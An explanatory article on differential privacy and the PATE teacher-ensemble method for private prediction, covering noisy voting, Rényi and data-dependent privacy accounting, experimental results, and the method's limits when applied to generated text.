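# The PATE Framework for Private Prediction: Teacher Ensembles, Noisy Votes and Their Limits for Generated Text

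## What does it mean for a prediction to be private?

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), introduced in 2016, is a method for using sensitive records in machine learning without exposing any one of them. An operator splits the records among many separately trained models, has the models vote on each question, and adds random noise to the vote counts before releasing the winning answer. PATE is a form of private prediction, a group of techniques that protect the answers people get from a model rather than the model itself. It was first used for simple classification tasks with a short list of possible answers, such as reading a handwritten digit. Researchers have since tried to apply it to language models, where the answer is free text and the privacy loss grows quickly.

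Such methods are needed because trained models leak information about their training data. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) describes an attack by Shokri and colleagues on the commercial prediction services of Amazon and Google. Although the attackers could only send inputs and read outputs, they were able to perform membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in the training data. If the training data came from an HIV clinic, membership alone would reveal sensitive medical information. The same attack can also fill in the missing field of a partly known record.

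Language models can go further and output the record itself. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) distinguish memorisation, where a model gives a training passage an unusually high probability, from extraction, where someone prompts the model and the passage comes out. Earlier attackers with no inside access extracted hundreds of word-for-word training passages, some rare and sensitive, according to the literature review in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The amount extracted rises with the size of the model and with how often a passage recurs in the data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got varying amounts of book text out of four commercial models from 2025, despite commercial safeguards.

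Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training set, on ten-token passages from Wikipedia (a token is a word or part of one). The model reproduced passages from outside its training set about 24% as often as passages from inside it, so roughly a quarter of such short matches come from predictable prose, while the other three quarters are still evidence of memorisation.

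Deleting names from the records does not solve the problem, because attackers can re-identify people by linking the remaining fields to outside data. A data holder wants a guarantee that does not depend on guessing the attack in advance.

### Differential privacy

The standard guarantee comes from a 2006 paper whose journal version is Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. Take two data sets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record; these are neighbouring data sets. Run the same randomised procedure M on each. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy (DP) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

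$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

The bound holds in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) interprets the bound from the point of view of someone deciding whether to contribute a record. When δ = 0, contributing multiplies the probability that any of the outcomes they fear will occur by at most e^ε. That is an increase of at most about 11% for ε = 0.1, and a factor of at most about 2.7 for ε = 1.

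For ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey by mostly Google researchers, calls values of ε below one strong and values below ten reasonable. But at ten the formula alone rules out very little, since an observer who began at even odds could end up 99.995% sure that a record was present. The argument for accepting such values is that the guarantee holds even against an attacker who has unlimited computing power and every other record in the data set, and real attackers usually have far less.

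The δ term is a small allowance for failure, and the failure can take quite different forms. For example, a data holder who published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise released nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With N records, about Nδ people would be completely exposed. The usual advice is therefore to set δ well below 1/N.

Two papers that both report ε = 1 may offer different guarantees, because the meaning of ε also depends on how neighbouring datasets differ and what counts as a record. At the same ε, the guarantee is roughly half as strong when neighbours differ by adding or removing a record as when they differ by replacing one record with another. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a banking assistant, where one customer may have several conversations in the data that all contain the same account number. A guarantee for single conversations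 can fail to protect that number.

DP also does not stop people from learning facts about the world. Dwork and colleagues imagine an observer who knows that Alice smokes and learns of a study that found a strong link between smoking and lung disease. The observer now thinks Alice is at high risk, but would have thought so whether or not she took part in the study. The guarantee covers only the difference that Alice's own record makes.

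A simple count shows how noise produces this. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its 1,000 patients have diabetes. The true answer is 131 with Alice's record and 130 without it. The most that one record can change a computed quantity is that quantity's sensitivity, and for a count it is 1. The hospital draws a random number from the Laplace distribution, a sharp peak at zero with tails that fall off exponentially, and adds it to the count. The density of the noise y is

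$$\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|y|/b},\qquad b=\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For ε = 0.5 the scale b is 2, and the standard deviation of the noise is about 2.8. If the hospital publishes 132.4, the noise must be 1.4 if Alice is in the data and 2.4 if she is not, and the first is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely as the second. No other published figure would change the odds by a larger factor. An observer who has all 999 other records and starts out 50% sure that Alice's is there too can therefore become at most 62% sure.

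The noise does not depend on the number of patients, so with a million records the published count would still be off by about 3, which hardly matters in a dataset that large. A histogram, which counts how many records fall into each of several bins, is just as easy to protect, because adding one record raises the count in one bin by 1, however many bins there are.

### Adding up the cost

If the hospital answered the same question 10,000 times with fresh noise, anyone could average the answers and recover the exact count. The measured privacy loss therefore has to grow with the number of releases, and composition is the rule for calculating the total. In its simplest form, the ε values add up, even when each question depends on earlier answers. The data holder can set a limit on total ε in advance, called the privacy budget, and refuse further questions once the answers have used it up.

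Simple addition overstates the damage, since a run of releases is unlikely to hit the worst case every time. One hundred counts at ε = 0.1 each cost ε = 10 by simple addition. A sharper theorem, advanced composition, bounds the cost of k such releases by

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)}+k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1),$$

which comes to about 5.9 here, at the price of a δ of 0.00001.

Most work on PATE keeps its accounts in another currency, Rényi differential privacy (RDP), which Mironov proposed. Let P and Q be the distributions of the output on two neighbouring data sets. The ordinary definition with δ = 0 caps the ratio P(x)/Q(x) at every output x. RDP caps a kind of average of it, the Rényi divergence of order λ:

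$$D_\lambda(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{\ln\sum_x Q(x)\,r(x)^{\lambda}}{\lambda-1},\qquad r(x)=P(x)/Q(x).$$

For continuous outputs, an integral replaces the sum. A procedure is (λ, ε)-RDP if the Rényi divergence of order λ between its output distributions is at most ε for every pair of neighbouring datasets. A larger λ gives more weight to rare outputs that are very revealing, and as λ goes to infinity the definition becomes the worst-case one, ε-differential privacy.

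RDP has a very plain addition rule. At a fixed λ, releases that cost ε₁, ε₂, …, ε_k cost exactly their sum together. At the end, an (λ, ε)-RDP guarantee converts into an ordinary one with

$$\left(\varepsilon+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda-1},\;\delta\right)\text{-DP}.$$

The first term usually grows with λ and the second shrinks, so people track many values of λ and report the smallest total. *Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) uses a tighter conversion, but this version is enough to follow the arithmetic.

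RDP also suits Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve. Gaussian noise has thinner tails than Laplace noise but cannot satisfy DP with δ = 0 at any ε. Under RDP, a count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has a privacy loss of λ/(2σ²). *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) adopted RDP for both reasons. If the hundred counts above are given Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10, the loss is λ/200 per count and λ/2 in total. With the best choice of λ, about 5.8, this total converts to ε ≈ 5.3 at the same δ of 0.00001. The Laplace version gave a higher ε, 5.9, even though its noise had a larger standard deviation, 14.

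Post-processing, which is any computation on a DP output that does not use the private data again, does not weaken the privacy guarantee. The hospital can round its noisy count, plot it, or feed it to another program. The bound also holds for any computation an attacker runs on the count, however much computing power they have.

Random sampling makes things cheaper still. Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, analyse the principle that a private procedure run on a secret random sample of the data gives a stronger guarantee than the same procedure run on all of it. The reason is easy to see. Suppose each record enters the sample with probability q. With probability 1 − q Alice's record is not in the sample and cannot affect the output at all. With probability q it is, and it changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. Averaging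 the two cases gives a new guarantee of

$$\varepsilon'=\ln\bigl(1+q\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\bigr).$$

With ε = 1 and a 1% sample, ε′ is about 0.017. The extra privacy from sampling disappears if the observer can find out who was in the sample.

### Protecting the model or protecting the answers

The noise can be added in two places. Private training adds it while the model is being trained, nearly always with DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which to shift the model's parameters to reduce its error on the batch), and moves the parameters a little in that direction. DP-SGD draws the batch at random and computes a separate gradient for each example. If a gradient is longer than a fixed length C, the algorithm clips it to C, which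 bounds the sensitivity by limiting how much any one example can contribute to the sum. The algorithm then sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and uses the result to update the parameters.

Sampling reduces the privacy loss from each training step, composition adds up the losses across steps, and post-processing ensures that using the trained model adds no more. Once training ends, the operator can therefore publish the parameters and answer any number of questions without further privacy loss. However, computing a separate gradient for each example is slow, and good results need much larger batches and a lot of tuning. The noise also tends to make the model worse.

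In private prediction, the operator trains models in the ordinary way, keeps them on a server without releasing them, and adds noise to their outputs. Dwork and Feldman define the guarantee over the full record of questions and answers, which must satisfy (ε, δ)-DP with respect to the training data for any strategy of asking questions, including one that adapts to earlier answers. They point out that many organisations, such as credit bureaus, already give access to their models only through an electronic interface.

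Every answer uses up part of the privacy budget, ε. In one method from *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020), the operator chooses the number of questions B in advance and gives each answer ε/B of the budget, which makes the noise B times as large as for a single question. After B questions, the guarantee starts to degrade. PATE can stop further privacy loss by using a fixed number of answers to train a new model, but those answers still use part of the budget.

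Ponomareva and colleagues call private prediction the weakest form of DP protection because only the predictions are safe to share. The guarantee no longer holds if someone steals the models. They add that private prediction may, in theory, need much less noise, since a single prediction reveals much less than a full set of parameters.

### Sample and aggregate

Adding the right amount of noise to an answer requires knowing its sensitivity, which is how far the answer can move when one record changes. A count moves by at most 1, but nobody can say in general how far a large neural network's prediction moves, and in the worst case it may change completely.

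Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith ran into the same obstacle with clustering in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (2011), the full version of a 2007 conference paper. A clustering program finds the centres of the natural groups in a set of points. For some data sets, moving one point makes the centres jump across most of the range of the data. Noise large enough to hide such a jump would make the answer useless, even for data sets where the groups are obvious and no single point matters.

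Their solution, sample-and-aggregate, treats the program as a black box. It draws many small random samples from the data, runs the program on each one separately, combines the results with a rule that a few odd values cannot sway, and adds noise to the combined result. Each record lands in only a few of the samples, so it can change only a few of the results, however much the program's output changes on those samples. For plain numbers, the median is a good combining rule. If two thirds of the results lie in a narrow range, the median lies there too, and changing a few results cannot move it out of that range. We then only need to analyze the sensitivity of the median, which is easier than analyzing the sensitivity of the program.

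The drawback is that each run uses only a small part of the data, so the method gives accurate answers only when the program produces nearly the same result on a small sample as on the full dataset.

Dwork and Feldman use the idea as their baseline for private prediction. They split the data into non-overlapping parts, train an ordinary model on each, and add noise when combining the models' predictions. Each record can affect only one model, and the method needs no new learning algorithm. PATE is a version of this approach that combines the predictions by a noisy vote.

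### How a language model generates text

Voting is a natural way to combine answers when each answer is one label from a short list. A language model builds its answer one piece, or token, at a time, using a fixed vocabulary of usually tens of thousands of tokens or more. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution.

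A setting called temperature adjusts the distribution before the model picks a token. If token i has score z_i, its probability at temperature T is proportional to exp(z_i/T). Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, so the model picks the most likely token more often. At temperature 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%, and the text gets more varied and more error-prone.

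The program then picks a token. It may sample from the whole distribution, sample from only the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling), or always take the most probable one (greedy decoding). With greedy decoding, the same prompt always gives the same text. The program appends the token to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats this until the reply is complete.

The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product of its token probabilities. If a model gives each of 50 tokens in a row a probability of 90%, it produces the full passage only about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per token, it does so about 60% of the time. Extracting a long passage word for word is reliable only when the model is almost certain of nearly every token.

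A language model makes a separate prediction for each token it generates. When the next-token distribution depends on private records, a 200-token reply is 200 releases from the same data, and each release uses some of the privacy budget.

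## How does PATE turn private records into safe labels?

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues introduced PATE in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) and tested it mainly on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They extended an earlier 2016 proposal by Hamm and colleagues, who had also trained one model on the combined answers of many. Hamm's privacy guarantee held only for simple models such as logistic regression, whereas PATE works with any kind of model, including deep neural networks.

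### From records to votes

The operator first divides the private records into n non-overlapping parts and trains one model, called a teacher, on each part. All the teachers learn the same task, but each can use any learning method. Papernot and colleagues used neural networks for the images and random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, for two tables of personal data. The division does not have to be random. For example, if 250 hospitals cannot legally pool their records, each can train a teacher on its own records.

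To label a new input x, the operator runs every teacher on it and counts the votes. Let n_j(x) be the number of teachers that chose class j. The operator adds a separate draw of Laplace noise with scale 1/γ to each count and releases the class with the highest noisy count:

$$f(x)=\arg\max_j\Bigl\{\,n_j(x)+\mathrm{Lap}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\right)\Bigr\}.$$

Papernot and colleagues call this rule LNMax in their 2018 follow-up. Only the winning label leaves the server, while the teachers and the vote counts, including the noisy counts, stay secret.

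Suppose Alice's record is in the data. It is in exactly one part, so it influences only one teacher. The other teachers vote the same way with or without it. Removing the record can at most change the vote of Alice's teacher, in which case one class loses a vote and another gains one. Two counts can change, rather than the one that would change in a histogram of records, because Alice's teacher still votes without her record.

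The privacy argument holds however the teachers learn, because it covers the worst case, in which a single record flips a teacher's vote. Even if Alice's teacher has memorised her record word for word, it still has only one vote. The operator therefore needs to know the sensitivity of the vote, but not that of any teacher. The drawback is that the noise must always be large enough to hide a whole vote, even when no single record would have changed one.

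The guarantee also covers groups of records in the same part, because changing all of them would still change at most one vote. An operator can therefore protect a customer as a whole, with no extra noise, by putting all of that customer's conversations into the same part. If the conversations are spread across twenty parts, they can change twenty votes, and the guarantee for that customer is much weaker.

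With Laplace noise of scale 1/γ, a change of 1 in one count changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^γ. Two counts can change, so the factor for the released label is at most e^{2γ}. Each label therefore satisfies differential privacy with ε = 2γ and δ = 0, however many classes there are. In their main experiments, Papernot and colleagues set γ to 0.05, so each label has ε = 0.1. The noise has a scale of 20 votes and a standard deviation of about 28.

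### A clear majority and a near tie

Take 250 teachers, ten digits and γ = 0.05. Papernot and colleagues give a formula for how often the noise will lift a trailing label above the leader. If the label trails by Δ votes, the probability is

$$\frac{2+\gamma\Delta}{4\,e^{\gamma\Delta}}.$$

Adding this up over all nine rivals gives an upper limit on how often the leader loses.

Suppose the image is a neatly written 7. Of the 250 teachers, 214 vote for 7, 16 for 1, 12 for 9, 5 for 2 and 3 for 4. The 7 leads by 198 votes, about seven standard deviations of the noise on one count. By the formula, the noise changes the winner at most 0.080% of the time. If Alice's record is removed and Alice's teacher switches from 7 to 1, the leading counts become 213 and 17, and the limit rises to 0.085%. Either way, the operator almost always releases a 7, and an observer learns practically nothing about Alice.

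Now suppose the image is a badly written digit that could be a 4 or a 9. The count is 118 votes for 4, 117 for 9, 10 for 7 and 5 for 1. Without noise, the released label would be 4. If Alice's teacher switched from 4 to 9, 4 would have 117 votes and 9 would have 118, so the released label would be 9. An observer who knew the other 249 votes could tell from the label how Alice's teacher voted.

After the noise is added, the 4 finishes ahead of the 9 in 51.25% of runs if it led by one vote, and in 48.75% if it trailed by one. Some other digit beats both in about one run in a hundred. An observer who was 50% sure which way Alice's teacher voted is about 51% sure after seeing the label. But the label is little better than a coin toss between 4 and 9, so in a near tie the noise protects Alice by making the answer unreliable. When the teachers have a clear majority, the answer is both safe and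 probably right.

Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues (2017), who include several of PATE's inventors, see the method's intuitive privacy protection as one of its attractions in their review *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems*. Someone with no mathematical training can accept that if 100 separately trained models all call a picture a cat, the answer probably does not depend on any one training picture. DP-SGD is much harder to explain to the people whose data it protects. Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that PATE has more components.

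### Two slips in the paper

The final version of the 2016 paper contains two errors. One is the statement that a large γ gives a strong privacy guarantee. A larger γ means less noise, and therefore weaker privacy. The mistake probably came from renaming the parameter. *Machine Learning with Privacy by Knowledge Aggregation and Transfer*, a 2016 workshop abstract by Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, wrote the noise as Lap(1/ε) and correctly stated that smaller values of ε give stronger privacy. *Semi-supervised knowledge transfer for deep learning from private training data* (2017), a blog summary with the same title as the paper, repeats the error.

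The paper also gives ε as 0.05 per query, although its own theorem gives 2γ, which is 0.1. For the neatly written 7, the tiny probability of releasing a 1 rises by nearly 10% when Alice's teacher switches from 7 to 1. The figure of 0.05 cannot be right, because it would allow a rise of at most 5.1%, while ε = 0.1 allows 10.5%.

*Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (2018) independently supports the larger figure. It presents a program that searches for cases in which an algorithm breaks its claimed privacy guarantee. The paper's correct version of the noisy vote needs noise of scale 2/ε, so a scale of 20 gives ε = 0.1. In tests, the program found violations as soon as the claimed ε was slightly too small, so the factor of 2 is needed.

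The error does not affect the totals that Papernot and colleagues report for whole experiments. In *Privacy and machine learning*, a guide to the published code, Papernot and Goodfellow (2018) tell users to enter 2/20 = 0.1 as the privacy loss per query.

### Why the teachers need a student

If an operator stopped here and let the public query the teachers, the answers would eventually use up the privacy budget. Papernot and Goodfellow point out that the operator would then have to collect new data and train new teachers. The operator could also never publish the teachers, since each one may have memorised records from its part of the data.

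PATE's last step solves both problems. The operator takes unlabeled public inputs, has the teachers label some of them by noisy vote, and trains a new model, the student, on the result. The student has no access to the private records. Its training is post-processing of labels that already satisfy DP, so it adds no privacy loss, and users can then query the student any number of times.

The operator can also publish the student's parameters. Papernot and Goodfellow explain that an attacker who inspects them could at worst recover the labels the student learned from, which are already private. The operator can then delete the teachers and the original records. But PATE does not stop the student from memorising its own training inputs, so those inputs must not be sensitive.

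The total privacy loss now depends on how many labels the student needs, so Papernot and colleagues looked for ways to train it with very few. The most successful was semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from many unlabelled inputs and a few labelled ones. They used a generative adversarial network, a pair of models that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into fake images, and the discriminator normally learns to tell fake images from real ones. In this variant, the discriminator serves as the student and sorts images into eleven classes, one for each of the ten digits and one for fakes. Every real image, labelled or not, helps it learn what digits look like, and it needs labels only to learn which digit is which.

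The student can even correct the teachers' mistakes. The noisy vote is right on 93.18% of MNIST images, so about 7 of every 100 labels the student receives are wrong, but the student trained on 100 such labels is right 98% of the time. Handwritten digits fall into natural clusters because people designed them to look different from one another. Papernot and colleagues warn that this result may not carry over to data such as medical records, where the classes are less distinct in the inputs.

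They also tried labelling first the inputs that a partly trained student was least sure about. For the same number of queries, this raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points over choosing inputs arbitrarily, but the adversarial network still did better.

A list of probabilities for all ten digits contains more information than a single label, and students often learn better from it. In another experiment, Papernot and colleagues compared the two on SVHN with 50 teachers and no noise. The probabilities produced a more accurate student, but the gain was too small to justify the extra privacy loss, so PATE releases only the top label.

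### How many teachers?

With γ = 0.05, the noise has a scale of 20 votes whether 10 teachers vote or 250. Suppose there are ten classes and all the teachers agree. With 10 teachers, the leading class is only 10 votes ahead of every rival, and it wins at most about one time in six. It loses at most 11% of the time with 100 teachers, and at most about once in 8,000 runs with 250. A larger ensemble can therefore stay accurate under heavy noise, or tolerate even more noise for stronger privacy.

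But adding teachers leaves less data for each. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so each of 250 teachers gets 240. The teachers average 83.86% accuracy on the test images, compared with 99.18% for a single model trained on all 60,000.

Voting recovers much of the accuracy lost by splitting the data, because the teachers' errors are partly independent and spread over several wrong digits, while the correct votes all go to the same one. Even with the noise, the 250 MNIST teachers together reach 93.18% accuracy. On SVHN, a harder task with about ten times as many training images, the teachers average 83.18% and their noisy vote reaches 87.79%. Papernot and colleagues chose 250 by trial, as roughly the largest number of parts that still left each teacher accurate enough.

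Beyond some number of teachers, splitting the data further leaves them too weak to agree and only adds wrong votes. That number depends on the data. In their 2018 follow-up, Papernot and colleagues divided 65 million images of printed characters among 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 teachers. The balance between privacy and accuracy kept improving as the number of teachers grew. Even with 5,000 teachers, each had 13,000 images, more than fifty times as many as an MNIST teacher.

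### The first results

The table shows Papernot and colleagues' results for students of 250 teachers. The last column gives the accuracy of an ordinary model trained on all the private data. The Adult task is to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The Diabetes task is to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days.

| Data | Labels bought | ε | δ | Student | Without privacy |
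|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 2.04 | 10⁻⁵ | 98.00% | 99.18% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 8.03 | 10⁻⁵ | 98.10% | 99.18% |
| SVHN | 500 | 5.04 | 10⁻⁶ | 82.72% | 92.80% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.19 | 10⁻⁶ | 90.66% | 92.80% |
| Adult | 500 | 2.66 | 10⁻⁵ | 83% | 85% |
| Diabetes | 500 | 1.44 | 10⁻⁵ | 93.94% | 93.81% |

The values of ε are lower than simple addition would give (100 labels at 0.1 each would total 10) because the accounting is data-dependent and adds less to ε when the teachers agree. On MNIST, ten times as many labels roughly quadrupled ε but made almost no difference to accuracy. Extra labels helped much more on SVHN, where doubling them raised accuracy by eight percentage points.

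These were the best private results at the time on both image datasets. Earlier in 2016, DP-SGD had reached 97% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 8. Shokri and Shmatikov had the best earlier result on SVHN, about 92%, but their guarantee covered each of the model's 300,000 parameters separately. Naively adding up the privacy loss across parameters gives an ε of more than 600,000, which is too large to provide any meaningful protection. The PATE paper won a best paper award at ICLR 2017, a leading machine-learning conference.

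The comparison with DP-SGD is not quite fair, however. PATE's student had thousands of unlabelled images that Papernot and colleagues treated as public, and they acknowledge that DP-SGD had no such help. These images came from the standard test set, with the labels removed. On MNIST the student trained on 9,000 of the 10,000 test images, which left 1,000 for measuring accuracy. The difference between 98.00% and 98.10% is therefore one image, and the one-point lead over DP-SGD is about ten images. The private Diabetes model's apparent lead over the ordinary one is also small, about eight patients out of 6,352, which is well within chance.

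Small leads like this deserve caution in private learning generally. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) re-ran eleven more recent techniques for private image classification. They reproduced all the original results, but only seven techniques fully delivered the claimed improvement on other data or with other models. They warn that privacy noise makes accuracy vary between runs, so one lucky run can be mistaken for an improvement.

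The 2016 figures are now mainly of historical interest because researchers have moved on to harder tests such as CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In Bao and Bindschaedler's survey, the one teacher–student method listed for CIFAR-10 reaches 70.8% accuracy at ε = 2.92. Private training reaches 96.7% at ε = 1 when it starts from a model already trained on a large public collection of photographs. Without any public data, the best private training result they list is 82.5%, at ε = 8.

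### What the method requires

PATE needs enough private data to divide into a few hundred parts, each large enough to train a teacher. With 1,000 patient records and 250 teachers, each teacher would train on only four records.

PATE also needs public inputs that resemble the private ones. Papernot and colleagues thought this would rarely be an obstacle because there are large public collections of text and images, and even some of medical data. *PILLAR* (2023), which presents a rival method for learning with little public data, gives a less optimistic account. Earlier PATE-style experiments on CIFAR-10 had used 29,000 public images, equal to 58% of the training set, though in one of them the teachers labelled only about half of those images. When PILLAR's researchers tried PATE-style methods with 5,000 public images, they could not get satisfactory accuracy. They had an interest in showing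 that their own method was better, but they say they tried hard to make the others work.

Sometimes the private data can supply the inputs. For example, an advertiser may know which users saw an advert, and only whether they clicked on it is sensitive. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) adapts PATE to cases where only the labels need protection. The student's queries are then private records with their labels removed, so the operator needs no public data. The privacy guarantee covers only the labels, not the rest of each record.

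Another option is to invent the inputs. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) does this for tables, where every column has a known type and range. It fills each column with random values from its range and has the teachers label the invented rows. The teachers here are copies of one fixed model, each given a different part of the private table as worked examples. The student, another copy of the same model, then uses the labelled rows as its worked examples.

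Across five two-class datasets, the invented rows gave an average accuracy of 71.2% at ε = 10. A similar method that used real rows as public inputs averaged 68.6%, but this difference is smaller than the spread of the results. Without privacy, the average was 76.7%. At ε = 1, real rows did better, with 61.3% compared with 55.6% for invented rows, while guessing would give 50%. Real rows also did clearly better when the task was to predict a number instead of a class.

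Invented inputs work for tables because a table has few columns, so a random row can look like a plausible record. But random pixels almost never look like a digit, and random words almost never make a sentence.

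## Why does agreement among teachers cost less privacy?

At γ = 0.05, each label from the 2016 noisy vote costs up to 2γ = 0.1, so simple addition gives ε = 10 for the 100 labels behind the MNIST student and ε = 100 for the 1,000 behind the better SVHN student. Advanced composition gives a lower total. With e^{2γ} − 1 rounded to 2γ, the bound for T labels is

$$4T\gamma^2+2\gamma\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

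PATE's founding paper, *Semi-supervised knowledge transfer for deep learning from private training data*, calculates this as ε ≈ 5.80 for the MNIST student (δ = 10⁻⁵) and about 26 for the SVHN student (δ = 10⁻⁶). Since e^26 is about 200 billion, the SVHN value offers almost no privacy guarantee.

Yet with the same votes, noise and labels, the reported values are 2.04 and 8.19. The difference comes from data-dependent accounting, which calculates the privacy loss from the votes the teachers actually cast.

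### Charging for the actual votes

The worst-case sum is calculated as if every vote were a near tie, but near ties are rare. On MNIST and SVHN, the class with the most votes led the second by an average of more than 60% of the teachers, or over 150 votes out of 250.

The first step is to find q, an upper limit on the probability that the leading class loses once noise is added to the votes. For the neatly written 7 in the previous section, where the class 7 got 214 of the 250 votes, q is 0.080%.

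The second step turns q into a privacy cost. With Alice's record in the data, the operator releases some label other than 7 with probability at most q. Without her record, that probability is at most e^{2γ}q. A 7 is therefore almost certain either way, and seeing one tells an observer almost nothing. Any other label could be more revealing, by a factor of up to e^{2γ}, but it hardly ever comes out. The Rényi divergence averages over both cases, so at order λ the label costs at most

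$$\frac{1}{\lambda-1}\log\left[(1-q)\left(\frac{1-q}{1-e^{2\gamma}q}\right)^{\lambda-1}+q\,e^{2\gamma(\lambda-1)}\right].$$

As q goes to zero, the expression in square brackets goes to 1 and the cost vanishes.

At order 9, the vote on the neatly written 7 adds about 0.0002 to the privacy loss, while the worst-case amount, 2γ²λ, is 0.045. For the badly written digit that split the teachers 118 to 117, q is 0.53. The data-dependent bound only holds for q below about 0.475, so the operator has to count the full 0.045, which is as much of the privacy budget as more than 200 clear votes would use.

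The operator adds up these privacy losses and converts the total to ε, which adds ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1). The 2016 paper used only orders up to λ = 9 in this notation, so its ε could not fall below ln(100,000)/8 = 1.44 at δ = 10⁻⁵. It reports exactly 1.44 for the Diabetes data, so the 500 labels there must have added almost nothing, and higher orders would probably have given a lower ε. For MNIST it reports 2.04, of which 1.44 comes from the conversion and only 0.60 from the 100 labels.

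*Quantifying Membership Privacy via Information Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2020) proves that more agreement always means less leakage, but for a different measure of privacy from the one used in the main PATE papers, neither of which proves this. The measure assumes an attacker who knows every private record except one. Leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which a released label can improve the attacker's chance of guessing something about the missing record. It is highest when the votes the attacker knows are spread evenly over the classes and lowest when they are unanimous. This holds for Laplace noise, Gaussian noise and any other noise whose density has a concave logarithm.

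In one example, there are four classes, γ is 0.1, and the attacker knows 100 votes, split 90, 5, 5 and 0. The label leaks at most 0.001, compared with at most 0.086 when the votes are evenly split. However, this measures an attacker's average gain, while differential privacy also limits rare but very revealing outcomes. The proof supports the intuition behind data-dependent accounting, but does not lower any ε.

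### Gaussian votes

In 2018, Papernot and colleagues replaced the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. They call the new rule GNMax:

$$\arg\max_i\bigl\{\,n_i(x)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\bigr\}.$$

Releasing a single count with this noise has a Rényi privacy loss of λ/(2σ²) at order λ. Alice's teacher can change two counts, so the loss for each label is at most λ/σ².

To find q, let n* be the leader's count. The leader and each rival get separate noise, and the difference between two such draws is Gaussian with variance 2σ². Adding up the chances that each rival overtakes the leader gives

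$$q\le\frac12\sum_{i\ne *}\operatorname{erfc}\left(\frac{n^*-n_i}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where erfc, the complementary error function, measures how much of a bell curve lies in its tails.

Turning q into a cost is harder than before. With Laplace noise, no outcome can be more revealing than e^{2γ}, but Gaussian noise has no such cap. Papernot and colleagues use the Rényi guarantees at two higher orders, μ₁ and μ₂, in its place. The cost at order λ is then at most

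$$\frac{1}{\lambda-1}\log\left[(1-q)A^{\lambda-1}+qB^{\lambda-1}\right],$$

$$A=\frac{1-q}{1-(q\,e^{\mu_2/\sigma^2})^{(\mu_2-1)/\mu_2}},\qquad B=\frac{e^{\mu_1/\sigma^2}}{q^{1/(\mu_1-1)}}.$$

As before, A covers the case where the leader wins and B the case where it loses. The best choices are μ₂ = σ√ln(1/q) and μ₁ = μ₂ + 1. The operator calculates this bound for each label, where it applies, and records the smaller of the bound and λ/σ² as the label's privacy loss.

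The table shows the result for three votes by 250 teachers on ten digits, with σ = 40 and λ = 14.

| Vote | Limit on q | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0.0045% | 0.00003 |
| 214 for the leader, 16 for the runner-up | 0.10% | 0.0005 |
| 118 against 117 | 65% | 0.00875 (worst case) |

The lopsided vote costs about one eighteenth as much as the split one, and the unanimous vote about one 280th.

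### Why the tails matter

Gaussian noise has thinner tails than Laplace noise, so it is less likely to overturn a large lead. For a lead of four times σ, Papernot and colleagues put q at about 0.018 with Laplace noise and 10⁻⁷ with Gaussian noise. The Gaussian figure is wrong, since their own formula gives ½ erfc(2), or 0.0023. They seem to have left out a factor of 4 in the exponent. The exact Laplace figure for one rival, with noise of scale σ, is 0.027, so Gaussian noise is about 12 times less likely to overturn this lead. At eight times σ, it is about 100,000 times less likely.

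Thin tails also matter more when there are many classes, because each losing class gets its own draw of noise and any of them could win. Suppose both kinds of noise have a standard deviation of 1. One Laplace draw in ten exceeds 1.14 and one Gaussian draw in ten exceeds 1.28, so with ten classes the largest Gaussian draws are typically no smaller than the largest Laplace draws. But one Laplace draw in 150 exceeds 3.05, compared with 2.47 for a Gaussian, so with 150 classes the largest Gaussian draws are typically smaller. A language model would need tens of thousands of draws, one for each token in its vocabulary.

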